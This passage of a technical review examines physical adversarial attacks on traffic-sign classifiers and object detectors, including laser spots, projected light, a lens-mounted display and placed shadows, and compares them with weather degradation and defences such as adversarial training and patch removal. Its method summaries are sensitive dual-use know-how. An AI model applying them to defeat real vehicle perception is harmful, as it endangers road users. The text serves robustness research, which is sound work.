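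Laser attacks also search over a few physical settings. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Duan and colleagues that disturbed a classifier with a laser beam. *Adversarial Neon Beam* (2022) describes a search over a beam's radius, intensity, colour and position. In *Adversarial Laser Spot* (2022), Hu, Wang and Tiliwalidi optimised a spot of laser light. They described their attack as the first light-based one to work in the daytime, although Zhong and colleagues had published their daylight shadow test three months earlier.

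More of the evidence on detectors comes from projectors and from devices on the lens.

| Attack | Source of the disturbance | Classifiers tested | Detectors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Cardboard that blocks sunlight | Two sign classifiers | None |
| SLAP | Projector aimed at a stop sign | Two sign classifiers | YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN |
| EvilEye | Display in front of the lens | ResNet-50, on 17 types of sign | YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN, on stop signs only |

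*SLAP* (2020) presents a projector attack that an attacker can switch on as a particular car approaches. According to a survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), it succeeded more than 77% of the time in tests from a moving vehicle on a private road. However, daylight makes a projection harder to see. Han and colleagues put the limit for earlier light-based attacks at about 120 lux of ambient light, which is dimmer than a typical office. Such an attack would work mainly at dusk or at night, when detectors also miss more signs with nothing projected on them, so its success rate needs to be compared with the miss rate for those signs in the same darkness.

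An attacker can also alter the view at the camera, which affects every object in the image. Han and colleagues cite two earlier attacks that put translucent stickers on the lens, but a sticker's pattern can't change. Their device, EvilEye, uses a small screen and a half-mirror to lay blurred coloured dots over the scene. Because the screen and lens change how the dots look, the team photographed 10,000 random dot patterns and trained a network to predict how a pattern would appear in the image. They then optimised a separate pattern for each type of sign. In use, a second sensor, such as a GPS unit with a map of signs, would determine which pattern to show.

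The test signs were models about 3 centimetres wide, and a distance of 47 centimetres represented 12 metres on the road. Outdoors, the attack on the detectors succeeded almost every time in light of up to 600 lux, which Han and colleagues compare to an overcast afternoon under partial cover. It weakened in brighter light.

To make the attack work in direct sunlight, Han and colleagues added a filter that blocks about 90% of the light from the scene. The results with the filter are hard to interpret. At 600 lux without the filter, dots optimised against ResNet-50 hid the stop sign from YOLOv3 in only 14% of frames. The same attack succeeded in 100% of frames at 5,000 lux with the filter, even though the scene should then look about as bright as at 500 lux without it. The filter may cause some misses by itself, especially since they kept the camera's exposure fixed. They describe no test with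 the filter in place and the dots switched off.

### Finding the worst natural conditions without an attacker

A test engineer can run the same kind of search to make a detector safer, by varying the fog, rain and sun height in a driving simulator and looking for the combination in which the detector performs worst. This measures worst-case robustness over natural conditions. Vassilev and colleagues did something similar when they ran a grid of simulated scenarios and examined eight difficult ones in detail.

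A search can miss the worst case. If 1% of the allowed conditions make the detector fail, 100 random samples have a 63% chance of including at least one, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance. If the share is 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 samples are needed for the same 95% chance. A search guided by the detector's scores may need far fewer, but it can stop at a condition that is worse than similar ones without being the worst overall.

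The engineer also has to decide which conditions count as natural. They would conclude that haze rarely fools a classifier if they tested with the uniform haze of Gao and colleagues, but that it almost always does if they tested with the varying haze. The second conclusion would apply to real haze only if real haze varied in the same way.

Zhai and colleagues hoped to reveal the dangers of natural rain, but they acknowledge that nobody can control it. Their search can choose where individual streaks fall. Real rain is unlikely to produce that arrangement, and if it did, the drops would have moved by the next frame. Fog density and sun height barely change while a car approaches a sign, so a failure caused by them can last for the whole approach. Searching over these slowly changing conditions is therefore more informative about the danger to a car, although it doesn't measure how often the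 dangerous combination occurs.

The worst condition can also differ between models. The dense rain optimised against Inception v3 fooled Inception-ResNet v2 only about 8 percentage points more often than ordinary rain did. An engineer who replaces or retrains a detector would need to search for its worst condition again.

### Hard cases

Some disturbances aren't clearly attacks or natural degradation. It helps to ask who chose the disturbance, from what options, and against which model.

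| Case | Who selected it | From what set | Against which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti painted as vandalism | The vandal | Anything they could paint | None |
| Dirty lens | Nobody | Dirt that reaches the lens | None |
| Tree grown across a sign | Nobody | Ways the branches could grow | None |
| Stop sign printed on an advertisement | A designer | Pictures that suit the advertisement | None |
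| Attacker who waits for fog | The attacker | Weather that occurs while they wait | The target detector, if they have tested it |

The graffiti and the tree are both ordinary obstructions, and researchers can measure their average effect by photographing a representative sample of real signs. Neither is a physical attack as defined here, because although the graffiti is deliberate, nobody designed it or the tree to fool a detector. They aren't a loss of image quality either, because a photograph of the sign can be perfectly sharp.

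It may be hard to tell vandalism from an attack by looking at the sign, because Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to resemble graffiti. Testing the marks on several detectors could help. If they fool one detector far more often than random marks of the same size do, but have little extra effect on the others, they were probably optimised against that detector. Marks that fool several detectors could still be an attack, because some attacks transfer well between models.

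Dirt on a lens is natural degradation, but like EvilEye, it stays in the same part of the image from frame to frame and affects every sign the car passes. Ten thousand frames filmed through one dirty lens therefore sample only one pattern of dirt.

A detector that reports a stop sign in the advertisement may not have made a mistake, because the picture does show one. The error is in treating the picture as an instruction to the driver. Whether the detection counts as false depends on whether the people who labelled the test images labelled pictures of signs as signs. If someone put up the same advertisement to make cars brake, it would be an appearing attack.

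An attacker who waits for fog changes nothing in the scene, so waiting isn't a physical attack under the definition used here. But average-case robustness would understate the danger. Suppose fog thick enough to hide a sign occurs on 2% of days, with each day independent of the others. A driver who passes on a random day has a 2% chance of encountering it, while an attacker who can wait 90 days has an 84% chance of getting at least one such day.

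Zhong and colleagues simulated a related attack in which the attacker does change the scene. They placed virtual cardboard so that its shadow would reach the harmful position at 8:30 in the morning. The attack worked on all eight German speed-limit signs they tried, lasting from dozens of seconds to several minutes. The classifier classified one 30 km/h sign as 80 for about two minutes and then as 20 for another 45 seconds. Such an attack would need sunshine at the scheduled time.

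A test's result depends on which disturbances were possible, how long each one lasts, and whether anyone searched them for one that defeats the detector. The attacker's motive doesn't affect it. *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022) points out that shadows were already a concern in traffic-sign recognition before anyone used them as an attack. A useful test would therefore report separate error rates for random and optimised shadows.

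When Zhong and colleagues retrained their US sign classifier on randomly placed shadows, the optimised shadow still fooled it in 59% of cases, down from 98%. They don't report the error rate for random shadows, so we can't tell how much of that 59% comes from the attacker's choice of shadow.

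## Whether adversarial errors and corruption errors have the same cause

Ordinary synthetic rain fools classifiers too, only less often than optimised rain does, so one weakness might produce both kinds of error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make this case for random noise. Their argument has three premises:

1. Random noise makes an image classifier get some share of images wrong.
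2. Because an image has thousands of pixel values, even a small share of errors in noise implies an error very close to the clean image, provided the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat.
3. The boundaries of trained networks are roughly flat at this scale.

If all three hold, nobody should be surprised that small adversarial perturbations exist.

### The flat-boundary formula

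Pixel values are on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise in this argument is Gaussian and adds an independent random amount, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each pixel value. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance d from a clean image that the classifier gets right. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so this part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then:

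$$
\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)
\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad
d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)
$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. When the error rate μ is below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so the minus sign makes the distance positive.

When σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, which is roughly 170 times the distance to the nearest error. For the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, the noise has length 5.54, only about 24 times that distance.

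An attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that affects the answer, whereas nearly all of the noise lies in other directions. A change of 0.23 spread evenly over the larger image alters each value by about 0.15 brightness levels on a 256-level scale.

### How well the formula fits real classifiers

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that increase the classifier's loss. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The search can overestimate these distances, because it finds a nearby error but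 not necessarily the nearest.

Individual images fit the formula less closely. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, but the search found one at 0.189. For a CIFAR-10 image, the paper gives a predicted distance of 0.081 and a measured distance of 0.159. The error rate printed with that example, 0.21%, would actually give a prediction of about 0.115, while 0.081 fits a rate of 2.1%, so one of the figures is probably a mistake. The measured distance is larger than either prediction.

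The paper also uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. All five models Ford and colleagues tested came close to this limit.

However, the theorem guarantees nothing about the clean image, only about noisy copies of it. Suppose a classifier misclassifies copies of a CIFAR-10 image only when they are more than 5.71 from the clean version. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves 1% of copies that far. A typical noisy copy is then about 0.17 from an error, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. Real classifiers don't seem to have boundaries like this, but that is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the theorem.

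An earlier paper, *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), supports the flat-boundary premise. It considers an attacker restricted to m random directions out of the n that an image allows. If the boundary is flat, the shortest successful attack should be √(n/m) times as long as it is without the restriction. On four trained classifiers, the average length was within 10% of this prediction, even when m was only 1% of n.

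Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, report results that fit less well. For each image, they found an attack and then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as large as the attack. On ImageNet, at least one of these changed the answer for 2.5% of the attackable images with one network and 1.4% with another. On German traffic signs the median was 36%, although a flat boundary would allow at most about 0.13%. The boundaries may bend, or the attacks may not have been the smallest possible. If the nearest error were about a third closer than the one they found, that would explain the traffic sign result.

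Ford and colleagues emphasise that a classifier's errors in noise show that adversarial errors are near. Sutton and colleagues start from similar geometry but warn that a classifier can pass a test with strong random noise and still have adversarial errors close by.

### Many boxes and strong patches

These measurements all come from classifiers. A detector misses an object only if every candidate box on it fails, so the relation between noise and attacks is different for detectors than for classifiers.

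Suppose a stop sign has ten candidate boxes, each with its own flat boundary at a distance of 0.23. Noise with σ = 0.1 pushes each box below the threshold in 1% of copies. If the boxes fail independently, noise hides the sign in only one copy out of 10²⁰. An attacker must also cross all ten boundaries, but independent boundaries are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the nearest image that hides the sign is √10 × 0.23, or about 0.74, away. This detector would almost never miss the sign in noise, yet an attack only about three times as long as one against a single box would hide it. In a real detector, overlapping boxes share evidence and their scores tend to fall together, so the gap between noise and attack would be smaller.

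Patches are also much stronger than the perturbations in these experiments. The closest theory is the √(n/m) rule of Fawzi and colleagues. Under that rule, an attacker who can change only 1% of a 224 by 224 image, a square of about 22 by 22 pixels, needs a perturbation ten times larger, with a length of 2.3 instead of 0.23. That is about 15 brightness levels per value within the square. Replacing the square with unrelated random colours produces a perturbation with a length of about 16, seven times what the rule requires.

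The rule therefore suggests that a faint patch could fool a classifier on a single image. But it assumes random directions, and a patch occupies neighbouring pixels that the attacker chose. Printed patches also have to work across many views, and they move the image much farther than anyone has checked that decision boundaries stay flat. The argument may explain why small digital attacks exist, but not why a strong printed patch works.

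### Why fog doesn't fit the argument

An error rate in fog can't simply replace μ in the formula, because fog moves an image along a path set by the brightness and distance of what is in the scene, rather than in a random direction as Gaussian noise does.

Even a classifier with a flat boundary can have adversarial errors nearby and make no extra errors in fog. Suppose it multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. If the weights sum to zero, the brightness that uniform fog adds to every pixel cancels out. The fog then only multiplies the total by its transmission, a fraction between 0 and 1, which shrinks the total without changing its sign. An attacker could still reverse the sign with a small change to each pixel. A detector built in the same way could miss objects in fog, because its score might drop below a fixed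 threshold.

Ford and colleagues acknowledge that the relation is more complicated for corruptions other than noise, and in their tests adversarial training made classifiers less accurate in fog. Sutton and colleagues report that natural changes to a scene can stop an adversarial image from fooling a classifier, while random noise rarely does. They infer that natural changes and noise affect classifiers differently, which is a reason not to use noise as a substitute for weather.

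### Other explanations and what they predict

Several other explanations of adversarial errors could also apply to natural degradation. Researchers developed them mostly for classifiers and clear images, so the predictions about fog and blur in this table are inferences.

| Explanation | Why a patch works | Fog | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile features | It changes fine patterns that the model uses | Few errors, since fine patterns fade no faster than coarse ones | Many errors, since fine patterns disappear first |
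| Reliance on texture | It adds misleading texture | Some errors, as texture loses contrast | Many errors, since texture disappears before outlines |
| Dominant local evidence | Its strong signal outweighs the object's | The patch keeps its advantage; misses of plain objects need another cause | The patch weakens before the object does |

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial errors to patterns that help predict the right class but that small changes can disrupt. In one experiment, they labelled attacked images with the attack's target class and trained a new network on them. The images still looked like their original classes to a person, yet the network learned to classify ordinary images. The patterns the attack added must therefore carry real information about the classes.

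If those patterns are mostly fine detail, this account fits the COCO-C results, where blur degraded detection much more than fog did. But blur also destroys information that any detector would need, so it could do more damage than fog even if the detector didn't rely on fragile features. The account may also not cover every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of trained weights and don't directly use such patterns. We would learn little from a patch that worked this way about how the detector behaves in fog.

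The evidence from detectors is better for reliance on texture, at least for natural degradation. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector on stylised images, in which the textures are replaced, and its performance fell less in synthetic fog. If adversarial errors had the same cause, the same detector should also resist patches better, but they didn't test this. *COCO-O* (2023) tested detectors on natural changes in image style and conditions. Training with replaced textures helped, but a detector trained to resist attacks generalised poorly.

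If a patch works by adding enough evidence against an object to outweigh the evidence for it, then it causes misses differently from fog, which reduces the evidence for the object. This would explain why the aerial patches kept most of their relative effect in simulated weather. The survey *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024) adds some indirect support, reporting that adversarial training against small pixel changes gave detectors only limited protection from patches. These two kinds of adversarial attack may therefore exploit partly different weaknesses.

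Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that adversarial errors can come from how a network represents concepts. A network often represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap and activating one partly activates others. An attacker can exploit this overlap by activating combinations that natural images don't produce. When a small artificial network had enough dimensions to keep its classes separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In image classifiers, the overlap between classes predicted the structure of attacks well when the last layer was narrow (a correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10) but poorly when it had one dimension per class (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues present overlap as one sufficient cause among several. Fog isn't optimized to activate harmful combinations,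 so overlap could explain an attack without explaining errors in fog.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compared adversarial errors with ordinary test errors on an artificial visual task with exactly known correct answers. The ordinary errors tended to lie near the true boundary between classes, where people also find the task hard. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the attacker could use only images that the task might produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest resembled ordinary errors. This suggests that many attacks work by using images outside the natural range. The study didn't test weather, but natural images include foggy scenes and usually don't include optimised patches.

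### No direct test on detectors

No experiment appears to test directly for a common cause in object detectors. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combines noise with adversarial patches designed against classifiers. Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO fell from 0.369 on clean images to 0.336 with a patch and 0.209 with a patch and noise. YOLOv8's fell from 0.367 to 0.159 with both. But the comparison doesn't include noise alone, which might account for almost all of the further drop. Even a strong joint effect wouldn't show that the two failures share a cause.

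*SemSegBench & DetecBench* tested the same detectors against both digital attacks and synthetic corruptions, so researchers could use its data to check whether detectors that are robust to one tend to be robust to the other. They would need to control for accuracy on clean images, because mAP on clean images and mAP under a simple one-step attack were highly correlated for most detection methods in the benchmark.

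Comparing objects within one detector would avoid this problem. For each object, researchers could measure the fog density at which the detector loses it and the smallest patch that hides it. If, among objects of the same size and clean confidence, those lost in thinner fog also tended to be hidden by smaller patches, that would be evidence of a shared weakness. A stronger test would change one property of the detector, such as its reliance on texture, and check whether fog and patches both caused fewer misses.

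## Whether training against one kind of failure protects against the other

If the flat-boundary argument is right, training that moves errors farther from an image should reduce errors under both random noise and adversarial perturbations. The argument doesn't cover fog or printed patches, so researchers have to test directly whether robustness to one carries over to the other. Their results depend on the types of disturbance, the size of the perturbations and the model.

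### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images and making new attacks as the model changes. For a detector, one round has four steps:

1. Run the detector on a batch of labelled photographs.
2. Calculate how changing each pixel would change the detector's loss.
3. Change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, but by no more than a fixed limit. Stronger versions repeat steps 2 and 3, often about ten times.
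4. Adjust the detector's weights to lower its loss on the altered photographs, usually together with unaltered ones.

The detector is now slightly different, so the next batch needs new attacks. In symbols, the procedure looks for the weights θ that make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

$$
\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]
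$$

The set Δ contains the disturbances that the attack may use. In the most common version, the attack may change every pixel by at most a few brightness levels, which nobody can do to a real scene. A printed patch changes far fewer pixels, but changes them much more.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained detectors on both kinds of disturbance at once:

$$
x' = x + M\odot\delta_p + \delta_g,\qquad |\delta_p|\le \tfrac{64}{255},\quad |\delta_g|\le \tfrac{4}{255}
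$$

Here δ_p is the patch and δ_g is the faint perturbation over the whole image. The mask M is 1 where the patch may change the image and 0 everywhere else.

The mask starts as a square placed at random within an object's box, with sides 0.28 times the box's diagonal. For a person 60 pixels wide and 160 tall, the square is about 48 pixels across. It is divided into 64 smaller squares, and the patch fills the 32 where changing the pixels affects the loss most, which is about 12% of the box. Half of the objects get no patch, so that the detector still learns to find ordinary ones. Without random placement, the detector could learn to use the patch's position as a clue to where the box should go.

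Finding the best position for a patch can require many extra runs of the detector, especially when an image contains many objects. Li and colleagues avoid these runs by using the same calculation to choose the small squares, update the attack and adjust the weights. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for whole-image perturbations alone.

### The frequency account

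Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made classifiers more accurate under noise and many kinds of blur but less accurate in fog and low contrast. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained this in terms of spatial frequency. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image, like the gradual brightening from road to sky. High-frequency waves change over a few pixels, like the texture of gravel.

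Yin and colleagues compared a standard CIFAR-10 image classifier with one trained with Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially. They added wave patterns of equal strength to the images, one at a time, and measured how often each classifier failed. The standard classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two withstood high frequencies much better but did worse at the lowest ones. With random noise containing only very low frequencies, the standard classifier made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

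Both training methods therefore seem to teach a classifier to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse patterns. This helps with noise and many kinds of blur, which mainly affect fine detail, but hurts in fog and low contrast, which mainly affect coarse patterns. Under the strongest contrast corruption, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Yin and colleagues filtered high frequencies out of images before passing them to a classifier. Accuracy improved under noise and blur but fell under fog and low contrast, as it had with adversarial training.

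However, Yin and colleagues found that training on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog reduced accuracy in fog, from 96% to 91% in the thinnest fog and from 74% to 46% in the thickest. If frequency were all that mattered, this training should have helped. A likely reason it did not is that fog fades the contrasts already in a picture, while noise adds random patterns. The frequency account can describe which corruptions a model handles better or worse after adversarial training, but it is not a reliable guide to what a detector should train on.

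It also gives little reason to expect protection against printed patches. Attackers usually include a smoothness term that removes the finest detail from the pattern, so a model that has learned to ignore fine detail may still respond to the patch.

### Why the classifier studies disagree

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They also found that training on a carefully chosen set of common perturbations can improve robustness to a common perturbation outside that set.

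Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, reached a different conclusion after 320 experiments on five datasets, including photographs of birds, cars and animals. They used six perturbations they call natural: elastic distortion, a wave-shaped distortion, a large dot covering part of the image, Gaussian noise, blur and changes in colour saturation. They adjusted each of these, and the adversarial attack, until it lowered a standard classifier's accuracy by 10 percentage points. They then retrained classifiers on one disturbance and tested them on the others.

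Adversarial training made classifiers less accurate under the natural perturbations. In some cases the drop in accuracy doubled, for example when a dot covered part of a bird photograph. Training on natural perturbations removed the whole 10-point drop that adversarial images caused on the bird and car datasets, and reduced it to 2 or 3 points on two others. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the adversarial images rose above the standard classifier's accuracy on clean ones.

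The small size of the attacks weakens that second result as evidence of protection. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2021) used the same 10-point rule on CIFAR-10 and reported a mean squared change in pixel values of 0.02 for the attack and 11.79 for Gaussian noise. The typical change to a pixel value was therefore about 0.14 levels for the attack and 3.4 for the noise, on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Resistance to such a small attack is weak evidence of resistance to a patch, which can turn black pixels white.

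Gulshad and colleagues also don't say whether they made new attacks against each retrained classifier. If they reused attacks made for the original classifier, those attacks may have failed only because the classifier had changed, and new attacks of the same size might still succeed.

The adversarially trained classifiers were also less accurate on clean images on four of the five datasets. Some of their extra errors on blurred or distorted images probably come from this general loss of accuracy, since Gulshad and colleagues measured every change against the standard classifier's clean accuracy.

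Studies can also disagree because they average over different corruptions. Suppose adversarial training raises accuracy by 10 points under each type of noise and blur, lowers it by 20 points under both fog and low contrast, and doesn't affect it under other corruptions. On the standard set of 15 corruptions, seven of which are types of noise or blur, average accuracy rises by 2 points. On a test with only Gaussian noise and fog, it falls by 5 points. An engineer who looked only at the first average could choose a model that is much worse in fog.

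The choice of corruptions can't explain the whole disagreement, because Gulshad and colleagues found losses even under Gaussian noise, where Yin and colleagues found gains. Differences in the data and networks may explain some of the disagreement. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. Adversarial training may therefore shift one model towards coarse patterns more than another.

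Gulshad and colleagues report that Laugros and colleagues found no transfer in either direction, and attribute the difference from their own results to having matched the strength of the disturbances. Matching them by how much accuracy the classifier loses gives it equal starting points, but doesn't make an attack of 0.14 brightness levels comparable to a printed pattern or to fog on a road.

### Detectors trained on small perturbations

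Making a classifier more robust doesn't necessarily make a detector built from it more robust. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) took classifiers that had been trained with adversarial images and turned them into detectors by training them further on COCO. One of the classifiers had a mean error on corrupted images 6.1 percentage points lower than that of its standard counterpart. The further training, which ran for up to 300 passes through the COCO training data, largely erased this advantage, and the detectors did about as well on corrupted images as those built from standard classifiers.

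Chen and colleagues therefore used a method, Det-AdvProp, that attacks the images during detector training instead. A detector has one loss for class labels and another for box positions. Attacking both at once can fail because they require conflicting changes to the pixels. Det-AdvProp attacks each loss separately and trains on whichever attacked image raises the combined loss more. It also trains on the clean image, and keeps separate statistics for clean and attacked images in the layers that rescale the network's internal values.

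Chen and colleagues tested adversarial training on six sizes of the EfficientDet detector. It raised mAP by 0.003 to 0.008 on clean COCO images and by 0.008 to 0.027 on the corrupted images of COCO-C. The second-largest version improved from 0.493 to 0.498 on clean images and from 0.301 to 0.328 on corrupted ones, so it kept 66% of its clean score instead of 61%. The small gains on clean images may partly reflect the choice of attack settings, because Chen and colleagues reported the settings that gave each size its best clean score.

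The detectors trained with Det-AdvProp improved under all 15 corruptions, with the largest gain, about 0.044, under Gaussian noise. This only partly fits the frequency account, which predicts the most improvement under noise but also predicts losses in fog and low contrast. Det-AdvProp's perturbations were very small, and its separate statistics for clean images may have preserved the detector's use of coarse patterns. Chen and colleagues found that larger perturbations lowered the smaller detectors' scores on clean images, so the same training with larger perturbations could give a different result.

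Kotyan and Vargas (2023), in *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors*, added a contrastive loss to adversarial training. The loss trains the network to represent an image and its attacked copy similarly, and different images differently. They trained Faster R-CNN on the driving dataset BDD100K and tested it with 19 synthetic corruptions. The table gives its mAP on some of them.

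| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.430 | 0.479 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.258 | 0.338 |
| Defocus blur | 0.279 | 0.375 |
| Contrast | 0.321 | 0.461 |
| Frost | 0.390 | 0.464 |
| Fog | 0.333 | 0.272 |
| Snow | 0.381 | 0.280 |
| Mean of all 19 corruptions | 0.311 | 0.367 |

The mean score across the 19 corruptions rose by 0.056, but the score on clean images also rose, by 0.049. Much of the gain may therefore come from a general improvement in the detector. The detector got worse only on fog and snow, which matter more for driving than most of the other 17 corruptions.

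Kotyan and Vargas suggest that fog and snow differ most from the perturbations used in training and can hide small objects completely. Hidden objects can't explain the loss, because the standard detector found more objects under the same corruptions. The frequency account doesn't explain it well either, because it groups fog with contrast, yet the score rose by 0.140 under contrast corruption and fell by 0.061 in fog.

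It is also unclear how much of either change comes from the adversarial images, because the study compares standard training only with the full method and doesn't test adversarial training or the contrastive loss separately. It gives no results against attacks, so it can't show that the same detector became more robust to both kinds of failure.

### Detectors trained on patches

Li and colleagues tested their detectors on detecting people, using a patch made by the method of Thys and colleagues and two kinds of adversarial clothing. AdvTexture covers clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT makes the pattern look like camouflage. They designed each attack with full knowledge of the defence it targeted. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The patch results come from INRIA photographs, and the clothing results from computer-generated people placed in photographs of real scenes.

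| Defence for Faster R-CNN | Clean photographs | Patch | Clean generated people | AdvTexture clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.962 | 0.373 | 0.864 | 0.002 |
| LGS (patch removal) | 0.959 | 0.241 | 0.864 | 0.039 |
| SAC (patch removal) | 0.962 | 0.571 | 0.854 | 0.003 |
| Jedi (patch removal) | 0.923 | 0.644 | 0.881 | 0.023 |
| PatchZero (patch removal) | 0.962 | 0.385 | 0.794 | 0.000 |
| Training on whole-image perturbations | 0.959 | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.305 |
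| PBCAT | 0.954 | 0.776 | 0.925 | 0.602 |

PBCAT lowers average precision (AP) on clean photographs by 0.008 and more than doubles AP against the patch. It also works against AdvTexture, although the training included no clothing. Against AdvCaT, AP rose from 0.003 to 0.564. The combination of disturbances seems to matter more than the patches alone. When Li and colleagues trained only on square patches, AP against the test patch was 0.354, slightly lower than with no defence. Adding the faint whole-image perturbation raised it to 0.728, and also choosing the most sensitive parts of each square brought it to 0.776.

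Li and colleagues suggest that training only on patches makes the detector fit those patches too closely. Making the training patches larger didn't solve this problem. In a version with 16 small squares per patch, doubling the width of the whole patch lowered AP against the test patch from 0.783 to 0.634, perhaps because a large patch covers too much of the object. If training on one set of patches can fail to protect against another patch, there is little reason to assume it will help in fog.

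Training on whole-image perturbations made two detectors more robust to patches and a third less robust. It raised AP against the patch from 0.373 to 0.561 on Faster R-CNN and from 0.024 to 0.235 on DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, but lowered it from 0.539 to 0.299 on FCOS, which predicts boxes in a single stage. PBCAT raised AP on all three, though only from 0.539 to 0.580 on FCOS. These comparisons involve only attacks, and even between two kinds of attack, whether protection transfers can depend on the detector.

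The physical evidence for PBCAT consists of four videos of people in adversarial clothing, recorded indoors and outdoors. The standard Faster R-CNN often missed the person, while the one trained with PBCAT detected the person in most frames. Li and colleagues give no detection rate for these videos.

Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because attacks usually get weaker once printed, so a defence that works against the digital version should work at least as well against the printed one. This reasoning doesn't cover bad weather, which can also hide a person who carries no patch. PBCAT may have made the detector better or worse at finding that person, but Li and colleagues didn't test it in fog, rain, snow or blur. PBCAT's faint whole-image perturbations resemble those that helped Chen and colleagues' detectors on COCO-C, but Chen and colleagues didn't combine theirs with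 patches.

### Training on weather, blur or stylised images

Training against natural degradation might also protect a detector against adversarial patches. Stylised training is one candidate because it pushes the detector to rely less on texture, but Michaelis and colleagues didn't test it against patches.

In the closest evidence from a physical attack, training Zhong and colleagues' road-sign classifier on random shadows only partly protected it from optimised shadows. Fog and adversarial patches have much less in common than random and optimised shadows do, so training against one may protect even less against the other.

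Covering parts of the training images plausibly prepares a detector for a patch better than adding fog does, because a patch also covers part of the object. In experiments by Gulshad and colleagues, training with large dots was among the most effective methods against disturbances not seen in training. But an optimised patch adds misleading evidence as well as removing evidence of the object, whereas a random dot only removes it. PBCAT's poor results with square patches alone suggest that even training with optimised patches doesn't always prepare a detector for a new one.

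A fair test would need a new patch for each retrained detector, because reusing old patches can make a defence look too strong. Li and colleagues used two further methods, T-SEA and NatPatch, to make patches against the standard Faster R-CNN. The PBCAT version scored 0.909 and 0.863 against these patches, but only 0.776 against a patch made specifically for it. The patches came from different methods, so the gap has more than one possible cause, but an attacker who can study the new detector has an obvious reason to make a new patch.

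### Patch removal in degraded images

Some defences leave the detector unchanged and try to remove the patch before the image reaches the detector. LGS smooths areas with sharp changes in brightness, and Jedi searches for areas with unusually irregular detail. SAC and PatchZero use trained networks to find the patch, then remove it.

Patch-removal methods can miss a patch, or they can remove part of an ordinary image and hide a real object. Li and colleagues' results show that the second mistake may occur even without bad weather. With no patch present, Jedi lowered AP on INRIA photographs from 0.962 to 0.923. PatchZero left AP unchanged on those photographs but lowered it from 0.864 to 0.794 on the generated people. A removal method can therefore seem harmless on one set of images and cause errors on another.

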